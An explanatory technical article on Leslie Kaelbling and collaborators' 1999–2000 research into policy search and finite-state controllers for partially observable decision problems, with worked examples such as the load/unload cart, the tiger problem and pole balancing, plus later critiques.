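# Leslie Kaelbling's work on policy search and finite-state controllers for partially observable problems

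## Hidden states and policies with a small memory

In policy search, a program solves a sequential decision problem by adjusting the parameters of a decision rule, called a policy, and judging each setting by the reward that the policy earns. In 1999 and 2000 Leslie Pack Kaelbling, an American computer scientist and roboticist, and four collaborators published papers on policy search for agents (robots or programs that choose actions) that cannot observe the full state of their surroundings. Such an agent usually needs some memory of the past to act well, and the best policy may need an unlimited amount. Kaelbling's group instead fixed a small memory in advance and looked for the best policy that could run on it.

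Three of the papers date from 1999, when all the authors listed Brown University as their address. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling gave the agent a few bits of storage that it could read and write. In *Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments*, Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues (1999) generalised the memory to a small automaton and trained it by trial and error. In *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (1999) searched for the best automaton given a full model of the problem. Nicolas Meuleau is first author of both automaton papers, which appeared at the same conference in Stockholm that summer.

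By the following year Kaelbling, Meuleau and Leonid Peshkin had moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, while Kee-Eung Kim was still at Brown. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* (2000), Peshkin, Kim and colleagues extended the method to teams of agents that share a reward. Peshkin's Brown doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning by Policy Search* (2002), brings together work on external memory, finite-state controllers and controllers for teams. Its most complex test is packet routing in a simulated telecommunication network. MIT issued the thesis as a technical report in February 2003.

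Kaelbling (1999), in *Remembrance of Things Past*, the abstract of a talk from early that year, named two strategies for an agent in an unknown, partly hidden world. The agent can learn a model of the world and then solve the model, or it can "learn a policy directly". The talk covered an algorithm that learns models for robot navigation and then "very recent work" on learning policies directly. Her earlier research had leaned towards models. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, assumed a complete and correct model, computed optimal behaviour from it, and showed that in some cases a small controller can be extracted from the solution. In the 1999 papers, the designer instead picks the controller's size at the start, and nobody computes the full solution.

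### The decision problem and the belief state

The formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of a finite set of states S, a finite set of observations O, a finite set of actions A, and three functions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. B(s, o) is the probability that the agent receives observation o in state s. R(s, a, s′) is the reward for the transition. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives earlier rewards more weight.

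If the observation always identified the state, the agent would not need memory, because every fully observable problem of this kind has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. When several states can produce the same observation, assigning one fixed action to each observation may not be optimal, and the agent's history can contain information about the state that its current observation lacks.

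A belief state packs all of that information into one object. It is a probability distribution b over the hidden states, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in each state s′:

b′(s′) = B(s′, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The denominator only makes the new probabilities sum to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and goes the opposite way with probability 0.1, and a robot that moves into an end wall stays where it is. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary cells. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its probabilities of being in cells one, two and four change from a third each to 0.100, 0.450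 and 0.450. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The robot is now probably in cell four, although none of its observations distinguished one ordinary cell from another.

The belief state captures everything in the history that is useful for choosing an action, so an optimal policy can be a function from beliefs to actions. But a belief is a list of real numbers, and observations can produce infinitely many different lists. If the best action depends on fine differences among them, no device with a finite memory can track every distinction that matters. An agent may therefore need its complete history to act optimally forever.

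A small memory is sometimes enough, but it is hard to tell in advance how small it can be. In the tiger problem, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands before two doors. Opening the door that hides a tiger brings a penalty of 100, and opening the other brings a reward of 10. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. If the agent starts with no idea where the tiger is, the optimal policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the other side. If the reliability of listening drops to 0.65, the necessary lead rises from two to five. The problem still has two states, two observations and three actions, but the agent's counter must now distinguish nine values at which it keeps listening, instead of three. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no way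 to bound the size of the optimal controller from the size of the problem.

### A cart that cannot see its load

The 1999 papers share a test problem, load/unload, that isolates the need for memory. A cart runs along a line of locations with an Unload station at the left end and a Load station at the right. It starts at Unload and earns a reward each time it returns there after reaching Load. It can move left or right. Its sensors identify the two stations but give the same reading at every location in between, and do not detect whether the cart is loaded.

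With eight locations there are 14 states. The cart is always loaded when it leaves Load and always empty when it leaves Unload, so each station has only one state. Each of the six middle locations has two, one loaded and one empty. The 14 states produce only three observations: Unload, Load and "between".

A memoryless policy, which the papers also call reactive, uses only the current observation. A deterministic one assigns an action to each of the three observations, so there are eight such policies, and all of them earn nothing. If the policy moves the cart right between the stations, the cart may reach Load but can never travel back, because when it steps left from Load it observes "between" and turns round again. If the policy moves the cart left between the stations, a cart that steps out of Unload returns at once, still empty. The policy's actions at the two stations make no difference.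 To earn anything, the cart has to move in opposite directions at places that look identical, depending on which station it visited last.

Random choices partly solve this problem. If the cart always heads inward from the stations and picks its direction by a fair coin toss at each middle location, it eventually completes its round. The outward and return journeys take an average of 49 steps each. If the policy could depend on the cart's load, the whole round would take 14 steps.

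Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed how badly a memoryless policy can do with an example of two states that look the same. In one state, action A gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while action B gives −R and leaves it where it is. In the other state the two actions swap roles. Take R = 1 and γ = 0.9. An agent that sees the state earns a discounted total of 10. A deterministic memoryless policy must repeat one action forever, so at best it earns 1 on the first step and loses 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of −8. Choosing between A and B with equal probability gives an expected total of 0, and no other fixed probability does much better. An agent that alternates between A and B makes at most one mistake, on the first step, and earns at least 8, but it has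 to remember which action it took last.

All of these gaps grow in proportion to R, so a stochastic memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than any deterministic one and still arbitrarily worse than a policy with memory. These results concern worst cases and absolute losses, and give little indication of how often the gap is large in practice. Singh and colleagues took them as a reason to search among stochastic memoryless policies, because they wanted to avoid the burden of estimating hidden states and thought that any use of memory would lead back to it. Kaelbling's group looked for forms of memory simple enough to avoid that burden.

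### Finite-state controllers

A finite-state controller, or "policy graph" in the 1999 papers, is a policy with a fixed set N of memory nodes. The agent is always in one of them. Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues describe a controller by two families of probabilities:

- ψ(n, a), the probability of choosing action a in node n;
- η(n, o, n′), the probability of moving from node n to node n′ after observation o.

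The agent draws its starting node from a further distribution, η⁰(o, n), which depends on the first observation. At each step the agent draws an action from ψ, the world changes state and produces an observation, and the agent draws its next node from η. The observation influences behaviour only through the choice of node. When every probability is 0 or 1, the controller is a deterministic automaton, with one action attached to each node and one outgoing arrow for each observation.

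Two nodes solve load/unload, whatever the length of the track. Call them Out and Back:

| Node | Action | Next node after Unload | Next node after "between" | Next node after Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out | right | Out | Out | Back |
| Back | left | Out | Back | Back |

In symbols, ψ(Out, right) = 1 and ψ(Back, left) = 1. The transition η(Out, Load, Back) = 1 turns the cart round at the right end, η(Back, Unload, Out) = 1 turns it round at the left, and the reading "between" never changes the node. The first observation is Unload, so the cart begins in Out. It drives right for seven steps, reaches Load, switches to Back, then drives left for seven steps and collects its reward, completing the optimal 14-step round.

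The node records whether the cart is loaded, which is the only hidden fact the controller needs. The cart's position is also hidden, but the controller doesn't need to track it, whereas a belief state would assign a probability to each of the 14 states. The information in the node doesn't fade with time, so the same two nodes would still distinguish the outward trip from the return on a track with a thousand middle locations. A policy based only on a window of recent observations would need a longer window for every location added to the track.

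Memoryless policies are a special case of this definition. The controller has one node per observation, and every arrow marked with observation o leads to the node for o, so the current node records only the latest observation. For load/unload, this controller has three nodes, one more than the controller in the table, but it still fails, so performance depends on how the arrows are arranged as well as on the number of nodes.

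### Memory outside the agent

Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling put the memory outside the policy, in a set of bits that the agent can set and clear through its actions and reads as part of its observation. The policy maps this observation to an action and has no memory of its own, so all information about the past is in the bits. They compared the scheme to a shopping list or a string round a finger, and borrowed the word "stigmergy" for it from the study of insects, where it refers to activity whose results stimulate further activity.

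One bit of memory is enough for the cart, with 1 meaning "on the way to Load" and 0 meaning "on the way back". When the bit is 1, the cart drives right unless it is at Load, where it clears the bit. When the bit is 0, it drives left unless it is at Unload, where it sets the bit. These rules cover all six combinations of an observation and a bit value.

In this version, the cart spends one step setting the bit and one clearing it, so the round takes 16 steps. A designer can avoid the delay by making every action both a move and a choice of new memory contents. The cart then sets the bit in the same step as it drives right from Unload, and the round takes 14 steps again. However, the agent has more actions to choose from at every step. L bits have 2^L possible contents, so the combined scheme multiplies the number of actions by 2^L, whereas separate memory actions add only L if each one flips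 a single bit. An agent with two moves and five bits would choose among 64 actions under the combined scheme and 7 under the additive one. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling usually preferred the additive scheme for this reason. They noted that it biases the agent against using its memory, because memory steps delay rewards and later rewards are worth less, but that most algorithms can correct the bias by not discounting those steps.

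External memory looks like a different idea from the finite-state controller, but it amounts to a controller with restrictions on its arrows. A memoryless policy needs one node for each distinct input. With L bits, an input is a pair made up of an observation and a memory content, and there are 2^L·|O| such pairs, where |O| is the number of observations. So the equivalent controller has 2^L·|O| nodes. Its transitions are only partly free. Whatever node the agent leaves, the next one must carry the observation that has just arrived, and the agent has a say only in the memory half of the pair. (The definition of η needs a small extension here, because the next node also depends on the last action.)

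For load/unload with one bit, the restricted controller has 2 × 3 = 6 nodes, against two for the unrestricted controller, but it is not necessarily harder to search for. When moves and memory writes happen together, each of the six nodes has four probabilities to set, one for each combination of a direction and a bit value. Each node of the unrestricted controller has eight, two for its action and two for each of the three observations that may follow. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues concluded that such structure helps when it suits the problem, which means that the designer has to know something about the solution beforehand. If the structure suits the problem badly, the best restricted controller may be worse than the best unrestricted one of the same size, or may need more nodes to match it.

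The same caution applies to the number of nodes. Once the designer fixes this number, the policy is a finite list of probabilities and the agent never has to compute a belief state. But the best controller of a given size may be much worse than the best policy overall, and Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithms don't estimate how much worse.

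## Learning a controller by trial and error

An agent without a model of its world can only run its controller, see how much reward it earns, and change the controller's probabilities a little. Both 1999 learning papers use gradient ascent, which moves each parameter in the direction that raises expected reward, by an amount proportional to the slope.

### The gradient without a model

Let w stand for any adjustable weight of the controller, and let a history h be the full record of one trial: the observations, nodes, actions and rewards at every step. If R(h) is the discounted total reward of the history, the expected reward is

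V = Σₕ Pr(h) · R(h)

The total reward of a given history does not depend on w, but its probability does. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

∂V/∂w = Σₕ Pr(h) · R(h) · ∂ ln Pr(h)/∂w

This is again an average over histories, so the agent can estimate it by running trials and averaging R(h) · ∂ ln Pr(h)/∂w over the histories that occur.

It might seem that the agent needs to know how the world works in order to calculate Pr(h). But Pr(h) is a product, with one factor for each observation and reward that the world produced and one for each choice that the controller made. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

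ln Pr(h) = Σⱼ ln ψ(nⱼ, aⱼ) + Σⱼ ln η(nⱼ₋₁, oⱼ, nⱼ) + terms for the world

(At j = 0, η stands for the starting distribution η⁰.) The terms for the world do not contain w, so they drop out of the derivative. The remaining terms depend only on the agent's choice probabilities, which the agent knows. The world still affects the estimate because it helps determine which histories occur.

A reward cannot depend on choices that the agent makes later, so each reward needs to multiply only the terms up to its own step. The learning rule is then

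Δw = α Σₜ γᵗ rₜ · [Zψ(t) + Zη(t)]

where α is a small learning rate, Zψ(t) is the sum of ∂ ln ψ(nⱼ, aⱼ)/∂w over all steps up to t, and Zη(t) is the corresponding sum for η. The papers call these running sums traces. The agent keeps its weights constant during a trial and applies the total change at the end.

For memoryless policies, which need only the action trace, this rule is essentially REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1988. The 1999 papers derived the rule from VAPS (Value And Policy Search), a more general method that Baird and Moore (1999) presented in *Gradient Descent for General Reinforcement Learning*. VAPS minimises an error e, which the designer chooses, with the update Δw = −α[∂e/∂w + e·Z]. The error can measure the inconsistency of the agent's value estimates, or be the negative of the reward, or mix the two with a weight β on the reward. At β = 1 the method is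 pure policy search and reduces to REINFORCE. In Baird and Moore's small test, a mixture learned faster than either error alone.

VAPS learned only memoryless policies. Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues extended it to controllers by adding the second trace, Zη, which credits transitions between nodes just as the first trace credits actions. They regarded this as their main novelty. External memory needs no second trace, because writing to memory is an action, but describing the memory as external or as controller nodes leads to the same algorithm.

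Their formulas for the case where each weight is a probability in a table appear to contain a stray minus sign. The trace for taking action a in node n is then the number of times the agent has done so, divided by ψ(n, a). The printed update multiplies this trace by −αγᵗrₜ, which would make rewarded choices less likely. Substituting e = −γᵗrₜ into the general VAPS rule gives a plus sign.

Many tasks, including load/unload, have no natural end, so they don't divide into trials. For these, Meuleau and colleagues ended the trial at each step with probability 1 − γ and stopped discounting the rewards. A trial then reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so on average each reward counts as much as it would with discounting.

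### Softmax weights and credit for surprises

Raw probabilities make awkward weights. An update can push them below 0 or above 1, and the rule fails if a choice has probability zero: the agent never samples that choice, even if making it slightly more likely would raise the expected reward. Both papers avoid these problems with the softmax rule, which turns arbitrary real numbers Q into positive probabilities that sum to one:

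ψ(n, a) = exp(Q(n, a)/c) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(n, a′)/c)

The temperature c controls how strongly differences in Q affect the choice. For this rule the action trace has a simple form, which Peshkin and colleagues derived for external memory:

Z(n, a) = [N(n, a) − N(n) · ψ(n, a)] / c

N(n) is the number of visits to node n so far in the trial, and N(n, a) is the number of times the agent took action a there. The trace is therefore the actual count minus the expected count, divided by the temperature. The trace for node transitions has the same form.

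Suppose a node has two actions, each with probability 0.5, and the agent visits it four times in a trial, taking the first action three times. The expected count for each action is two, so at temperature 1 the traces are +1 and −1. If the trial ends with an undiscounted reward of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first action's weight rises by 0.1 and the second's falls by 0.1, which raises the probability of the first action from 0.5 to about 0.55. A final reward of −1 would lower it to about 0.45.

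Unlikely choices receive larger adjustments. A single choice leaves a trace of 0.95 if its probability was 0.05, but only 0.05 if its probability was 0.95. After an unusually bad trial, most of the adjustment therefore applies to the unlikely choices the agent made.

Peshkin and colleagues also wrote that the updates tend to zero as trials grow longer, which they thought sensible because a late reward is little evidence about any one action. But the updates shrink only if the final reward is discounted. Each visit adds a random amount with mean zero to the trace, so the trace's typical size grows with the square root of the number of visits. Without discounting, longer trials therefore make the updates noisier.

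### Five small problems

Peshkin and colleagues compared VAPS with SARSA, a value-based algorithm that stores an estimate of future reward for each input-action pair. In the version they used, SARSA(1), the agent waits until the end of a trial, then moves the estimate for each pair it used towards the total reward that followed. They chose SARSA over the better-known Q-learning because it evaluates the policy the agent is following. When several states look alike, the value of an action depends on how often the agent is in each of them, which depends on the policy.

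The five test problems were a small example from Baird and Moore, a maze with 11 states and six observations, load/unload problems with three and five locations, and a variant of the five-location problem with a second loading place. Baird and Moore's example needs no memory. In the others, the agent had one bit of external memory, which it could set with one action and clear with another. A trial ended when the agent reached the goal or after four times the optimal number of steps, in which case the agent received a reward of −1.

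Both algorithms easily solved the first three problems. On the last two, Peshkin and colleagues averaged 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. VAPS needed β at or very near 1, so the mixture that had helped Baird and Moore did not help here. Value estimates were unreliable because the inputs hid so much of the state.

On ordinary load/unload with five locations, the two algorithms performed about equally well. Most runs reached the optimal trial length of nine steps (eight moves and one change of the bit) and stayed there, though a few reached it and then diverged.

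In the final problem, the agent received a punishment instead of a reward if it picked up its load at the wrong place. VAPS(1) consistently came close to the optimal policy and SARSA(1) did not. Even with a good policy, the agent sometimes loads at the wrong place because it keeps exploring. SARSA(1) then lowers its estimates for every action on the route, including the correct ones. VAPS(1) penalizes the wrong turn 19 times as much as each correct move if the wrong turn had a probability of 0.05 and each correct move 0.95.

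Peshkin and colleagues designed this problem to expose the difference, so it shows that SARSA can fail for this reason but not how often it would. The learning rate may have contributed to the failure. It never fell below 0.5, so one punished trial could move every estimate on the route halfway towards the punishment. But the researchers had tried a broad range of settings and found that this rate worked well for both algorithms.

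### Balancing a pole without seeing its speed

Meuleau and colleagues tested the controller version on pole balancing, a standard control problem in which a cart must move left and right to keep a hinged pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. A memoryless policy can balance the pole if it receives all four values. In the harder setting, the agent never received the two speeds, so it had to infer them from earlier readings.

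The agent made 50 decisions per second. To measure its progress, Meuleau and colleagues froze the policy, ran 200 trials and averaged their lengths. All probabilities started uniform.

SARSA learned much faster than the original VAPS when the problem was fully observable, and VAPS with a two-node controller was even slower. Meuleau and colleagues concluded that value-based learning was far more efficient for this version of the problem. They attributed the controller's slower learning to its larger space of policies.

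With the speeds hidden, the memoryless policies failed. Controllers with 2, 3, 4 and 10 nodes all improved gradually, and those with more nodes balanced the pole for longer. Performance rose in steps, which made it hard to predict where it would level off. The experiment stopped at 500,000 iterations for lack of time, without showing that any controller could balance the pole indefinitely. Gradient ascent did find a useful way to store past observations without any instruction about what to remember.

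Several researchers had trained systems to balance a pole with partial information before Meuleau and colleagues, who wrote that to their knowledge nobody had. In *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, Schmidhuber described experiments from 1990 with a recurrent neural network (a network that feeds its own earlier activity back in as input) that was not told the speeds of the cart and pole. Given a perfect model of the cart and pole, it balanced for more than 1,000 steps in some trials, though it also could not balance indefinitely. In *A Comparison between Cellular Encoding and Direct Encoding for Genetic Neural Networks*, Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to breed networks that balanced two poles on one cart without speeds, and reported that earlier studies had already covered a single pole. Kaelbling had noted in *Finite-history-window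 Approach*, a page of her 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, that Lin and Mitchell learned a pole-balancing task from a fixed window of recent history. None of these projects trained a finite-state controller by policy gradient, so Meuleau and colleagues may still have been the first to learn the task that way.

Later results on the same task were less favourable to finite-state controllers. Wierstra, Förster and colleagues (2010) reported in *Recurrent policy gradients* that such controllers had not learned to balance a single pole without observing speeds for more than 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 decisions per second. Their own policy gradient method, which trained a long short-term memory (LSTM) recurrent network, passed 100,000 steps. They conjectured that a finite-state controller learns slowly because it must learn random memory transitions and a policy at the same time. An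 LSTM updates its memory deterministically, and only its actions are random. The advantage may come more from the form of memory than from policy search, since Bakker, in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, had already used an LSTM with a value-based method to learn a difficult variation of pole balancing.

### When the nodes are interchangeable

A more specific objection concerns the controller's initial weights. Baxter and Bartlett (2000, online 2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent*, adapted the gradient rule to a single endless run by shrinking the trace a little at every step, so that recent choices received more credit. Their policies had no memory. Aberdeen and Baxter (2002, online 2025), in *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs*, added memory nodes and found that controllers with small random initial weights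 did not learn to use them on non-trivial problems.

They proved that the gradient of expected reward with respect to every memory parameter is exactly zero in the extreme case where all nodes choose actions with the same probabilities and the probabilities for the next node do not depend on the current one. If the agent acts the same way in every node, it makes no difference which node it is in, so no small change to the transitions can alter its reward.

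The action parameters can still have a nonzero gradient, but following it may not help. If the agent is also equally likely to enter every node, an exact gradient step changes the action parameters in the same way in every node. The nodes therefore remain identical after every step, and the controller never acquires a memory. Meuleau and colleagues started from uniform probabilities, which have this symmetry.

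Two easy ways to break the symmetry between nodes are to estimate the gradient from a few trials, as the 1999 learning algorithm does, and to start every trial in the same node. With only a few trials, the agent will by chance take a rewarded action more often in one node than in another, so the nodes begin to behave differently. If every trial starts in the same node, that node makes the first decision each time, and its actions receive a different gradient from those of the other nodes. Once two nodes behave differently, it matters which one the agent enters, so the memory parameters also have a nonzero gradient.

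Aberdeen and Baxter acknowledged that a single gradient step may be enough to break the conditions of their theorem, but in practice the slope remains tiny while the nodes are nearly alike. They therefore used many nodes but allowed each to lead to only a few others, chosen at random. Different observation sequences then tend to lead to different nodes from the beginning, and the agent can discover which nodes are worth reaching.

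They tested the remedy on Heaven/Hell, a problem in which the agent must visit a signpost, remember which way it pointed, and later turn left or right accordingly. A controller with three nodes is enough in theory, but they used one with 20. The best possible policy earns 9.09 per 100 steps.

| How the gradient was obtained | Next nodes allowed | Average reward per 100 steps | Runs that reached 5, out of 10 |
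|---|---|---|---|
| Computed from a model | 3 | 9.01 | 10 |
| Computed from a model | all 20 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Sampled from experience | 3 | 6.49 | 8 |
| Sampled from experience | all 20 | 0.018 | 0 |

On this problem, sampling noise alone did not move the fully connected controller out of the flat region, even with ten million steps of experience for each gradient estimate. The remedy adds nodes, however, and Boularias and Chaib-draa (2009) pointed out in *Predictive Representations for Policy Gradient in POMDPs* that these bring extra parameters, which can delay convergence.

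Boularias and Chaib-draa also showed how a controller with distinct nodes can still get stuck. In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of ½ or right for a reward of 1. It first enters one of two memory nodes, the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. In the first node it goes left with probability q, and in the second it goes right with probability 1 − q. Any other action earns nothing, so the expected reward is

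V = ½pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The best setting is p = q = 0, which gives a reward of 1. But p = q = 1 gives ½ and is a local optimum, because a small reduction in either parameter, or both, lowers the reward. Gradient ascent from p = q = 0.5 reaches the better policy, but from any starting point where both exceed ⅔ it converges to the worse one. To leave the local optimum, the agent would have to change its memory and its actions together, and the reward would fall before it rose.

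### Why binary memory was hard to use

Two decades later, in *The Act of Remembering* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues investigated a separate problem, that standard learning algorithms may be unable to control an external memory reliably. They suspected this was why little work had followed the first experimental results for learned binary memory, which they credited to Peshkin and colleagues. They noted that those successes were in small environments that needed only one bit.

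One of their tests was a small grid in which a force pulls the agent down and away from a cookie. Pressing a button turns the force off. One bit is enough to record whether the agent has pressed the button, but neither of the two standard algorithms they tried learned to use the bit consistently.

The trouble arises partly because the number of actions grows exponentially as bits are added, and partly because the agent can write things that are not true. If it records that the force is off before it has touched the button, its next input looks like one from which it usually reaches the cookie. An algorithm that judges an action by the estimated value of the next input will therefore overrate writing the false record.

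A second test makes the error easy to calculate. The agent must perform actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order to earn a reward of 1, and it always sees the same observation. Its memory holds the last action it chose to save. Suppose it has learned the correct sequence, and γ = 0.9. Starting with action 1 is worth 0.81, because the reward comes two steps later. If the agent starts with action 2, its memory looks as it normally does one step before the reward, so a one-step estimate gives this mistake a value of 0.9, although its true value is zero. The agent therefore switches to action 2, loses the reward, relearns the sequence and makes the same mistake again.

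Judging actions by rewards over many steps reduces this error. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that an algorithm looking 20 steps ahead did far better on the grid than one looking 5 steps ahead. VAPS(1) and SARSA(1) use the rewards of the whole trial, so the 1999 experiments largely avoided it.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also replaced the arbitrary bits of memory with a short list of past observations. At each step, the agent decides whether to save its current observation, so the list may omit events but contains only what the agent observed. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. On two navigation problems, agents with a list of six observations succeeded, while agents with an LSTM did no better than chance. On two further problems built to test memory, agents with a list of three performed reliably, while about half of the LSTM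 runs ended in poor policies.

The list did not remove the problem of local optima. In a variant of the three-action task, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave an idealised learner the exact value of every action and let it improve its policy in small steps. It still settled on an inferior policy, although the best policy needed only a one-item list. A longer list solved the problem in that task, but they proved that no size of binary memory guarantees convergence to the best policy in general.

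## Searching for controllers with a known model, and the comparison with value-based methods

Given a complete model of the problem, a program can calculate the expected reward of any policy without trial runs. In the 1990s, the standard way to use a model was to compute a value function, which gives the best expected reward obtainable from each belief state. Kaelbling helped develop one of the leading algorithms for this.

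### Value functions over beliefs

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem has one action left, and let b be the probability that the tiger is behind the left door. Its expected rewards are:

- 10 − 110b for opening the left door;
- 110b − 100 for opening the right door;
- −1 for listening.

Each of these is a straight line in b, and the value function is the highest of the three lines at each point. The agent should open the left door if b is below 0.1, open the right door if b is above 0.9, and listen otherwise.

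With more steps left, a plan is a tree: it specifies an action and then, for each possible observation, a shorter plan to follow. If α(s) is the plan's expected reward when the true state is s, its expected reward from belief b is Σₛ b(s)α(s), which is again linear in b. The value function with t steps left is therefore the maximum of a set of linear functions:

Vₜ(b) = max over α of Σₛ b(s)α(s)

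A finite list of vectors α thus describes the value of infinitely many beliefs.

Dynamic programming builds the list of plans for t steps from the list for t − 1 steps. Each new plan consists of one of |A| actions and an old plan to follow after each of |O| observations, so m old plans give |A|·m^|O| candidates. The algorithm then prunes every candidate that is not the best at any belief. In the tiger problem, the three one-step plans produce 3 × 3² = 27 two-step candidates. Only five remain after pruning, and all begin by listening.

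Pruning is essential because the number of vectors grows so fast in the worst case. With 2 actions and 3 observations, an unpruned list grows from 1 vector to 2, then 16, then 8,192, then about 1.1 trillion.

*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) introduced the witness algorithm, which avoids generating most of the useless candidates. It starts with a short list of plans and uses linear programming to look for a belief at which the list underestimates the true value, a "witness" that a plan is missing. The algorithm adds the best plan for that belief and repeats the search until no witness remains. The version described by Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) builds a separate list for each first action. One update takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and of these lists, but the lists can be exponentially long.

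The largest problem in the 1994 paper had 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations, and the algorithm produced a four-node controller for it in under half an hour. Four years later, Kaelbling and colleagues judged the algorithm impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Both can be true because the amount of computation depends heavily on how many plans are useful, and a larger problem can have few of them.

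### Calculating what a controller earns

Anthony Cassandra also worked with Meuleau, Kim and colleagues on the 1999 search for controllers with a known model. Their method rests on a property that Eric Hansen had already used: given the current node n and the current state s, earlier events make no difference to the probabilities of the next node and state. The pairs (n, s) therefore form a Markov chain, with transition probabilities

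T̄((n, s), (n′, s′)) = Σₐ ψ(n, a) T(s, a, s′) Σₒ B(s′, o) η(n, o, n′)

If C(n, s) is the expected immediate reward in each pair, the value of the controller solves

V = C + γT̄V

This gives one linear equation for each pair, so load/unload with eight locations and two nodes has 2 × 14 = 28 equations. With a reward of 1 per delivery, the optimal controller receives its first reward on the 14th step and another every 14 steps after that, so the solution at the start is γ¹³/(1 − γ¹⁴), or about 0.33 at γ = 0.9.

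Evaluating one controller is therefore easy, but there may be very many of them. With the starting node fixed, load/unload has only 256 deterministic two-node controllers, because there are 2² ways to assign actions to the nodes and 2⁶ ways to direct the six arrows. The maze problem in the same paper has 4 actions and 9 observations. With four nodes, there are 4⁴ ways to assign actions and 4³⁶ ways to direct the arrows, which gives 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, controllers.

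Meuleau, Kim and colleagues proved that finding the best deterministic controller of a given size, possibly with restrictions on its actions and arrows, is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their short proof builds on Michael Littman's result that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. It treats a controller as a memoryless policy for a larger problem, in which the agent sees its node but not the state. This shows only that finding a controller is no harder than Littman's problem. It is also at least as hard, because a memoryless policy is a controller with fixed arrows, and any method that handles restricted controllers therefore solves Littman's problem too.

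Limiting memory still makes the problem easier in theory. *My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 1999, online 2013) pointed out that finding the best unrestricted policy is uncomputable over an infinite number of steps. Over a finite number, it is PSPACE-hard, which is generally believed to be worse than NP-hard.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound, the first of the two search methods in the 1999 paper, always finds the best deterministic controller of the chosen size, given enough time. It fills in the controller one choice at a time and calculates an upper bound on the value each partial controller could have once completed. If the bound is below the value of a complete controller it has already found, it discards the partial controller and all its completions.

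The upper bound is the value that an imaginary agent could achieve if it saw the true state. This agent must follow the choices already fixed, but it can make each remaining choice differently in every state, so no real controller with the same fixed choices can achieve a higher value. The bound never rises as the search fixes more choices, and it equals the true value when the controller is complete.

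The program assigns actions to nodes before it directs any arrows, because the bound can't rule out any controllers until some node has an action. Before then, the imaginary agent can act perfectly in every state, however the arrows run, so the bound equals the value of the fully observable problem. In load/unload, a controller with "right" in both nodes can never bring the cart back, and one with "left" in both can never fetch a load, so both have a bound of zero. Once the program has found any controller that earns a reward, it can therefore discard 128 of the 256 candidates without examining their arrows.

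Renaming the nodes does not change a controller's behaviour, so the program also imposes an order on the nodes' actions to avoid examining the same controller repeatedly. This cuts the running time by a factor of up to |N|!, which is 24 for four nodes. The search still takes time exponential in the number of free choices in the worst case.

### Exact gradient ascent

The other method adjusts a stochastic controller by gradient ascent, as the learning algorithm does, but calculates the gradient from the model instead of estimating it from trials. Differentiating the equation for V with respect to one of the controller's probabilities, x, gives

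∂V/∂x = [∂C/∂x + γ(∂T̄/∂x)V] + γT̄(∂V/∂x)

This equation has the same form as the one for V, with the bracket in place of C. The program can therefore solve one system of equations for V and one more for each adjustable probability. It projects each step so the probabilities stay valid. With an exact gradient, the method converges to a local optimum, which may be far from the best controller.

### How far the search scaled

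On load/unload tracks of increasing length, branch and bound was clearly faster than gradient ascent, which became numerically unstable as the number of states grew. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues gave both methods the optimal number of nodes and stopped gradient ascent once it reached 99% of the optimal value. They also fixed the starting node, because otherwise the uniform initial controller is an unstable equilibrium. This is an instance of the symmetry that Aberdeen and Baxter later analysed. The test favoured branch and bound because there were only 256 candidates at any track length, few enough to evaluate them all.

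The mazes were a harder test. The agent could sense its orientation and the walls around its square, but not its location, and its moves sometimes failed. The mazes had a regular layout and ranged from 9 to 989 states. Branch and bound found the best four-node controller for the largest maze in under six hours, and its running time grew almost linearly with the number of states. The number of possible controllers stays at 4⁴⁰ however large the maze is, so a larger maze mainly makes each controller take longer to evaluate.

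A maze of 989 states was far beyond the published limits of exact value-based methods, but Meuleau, Kim and colleagues did not run a value-based solver on the mazes. They also gave the search a controller size of four nodes, the minimum needed to solve the mazes. The result shows that the search can handle many states when a very small controller is enough and the designer knows its size. The researchers recommended the method for problems with many states, few observations and simple policies that work well.

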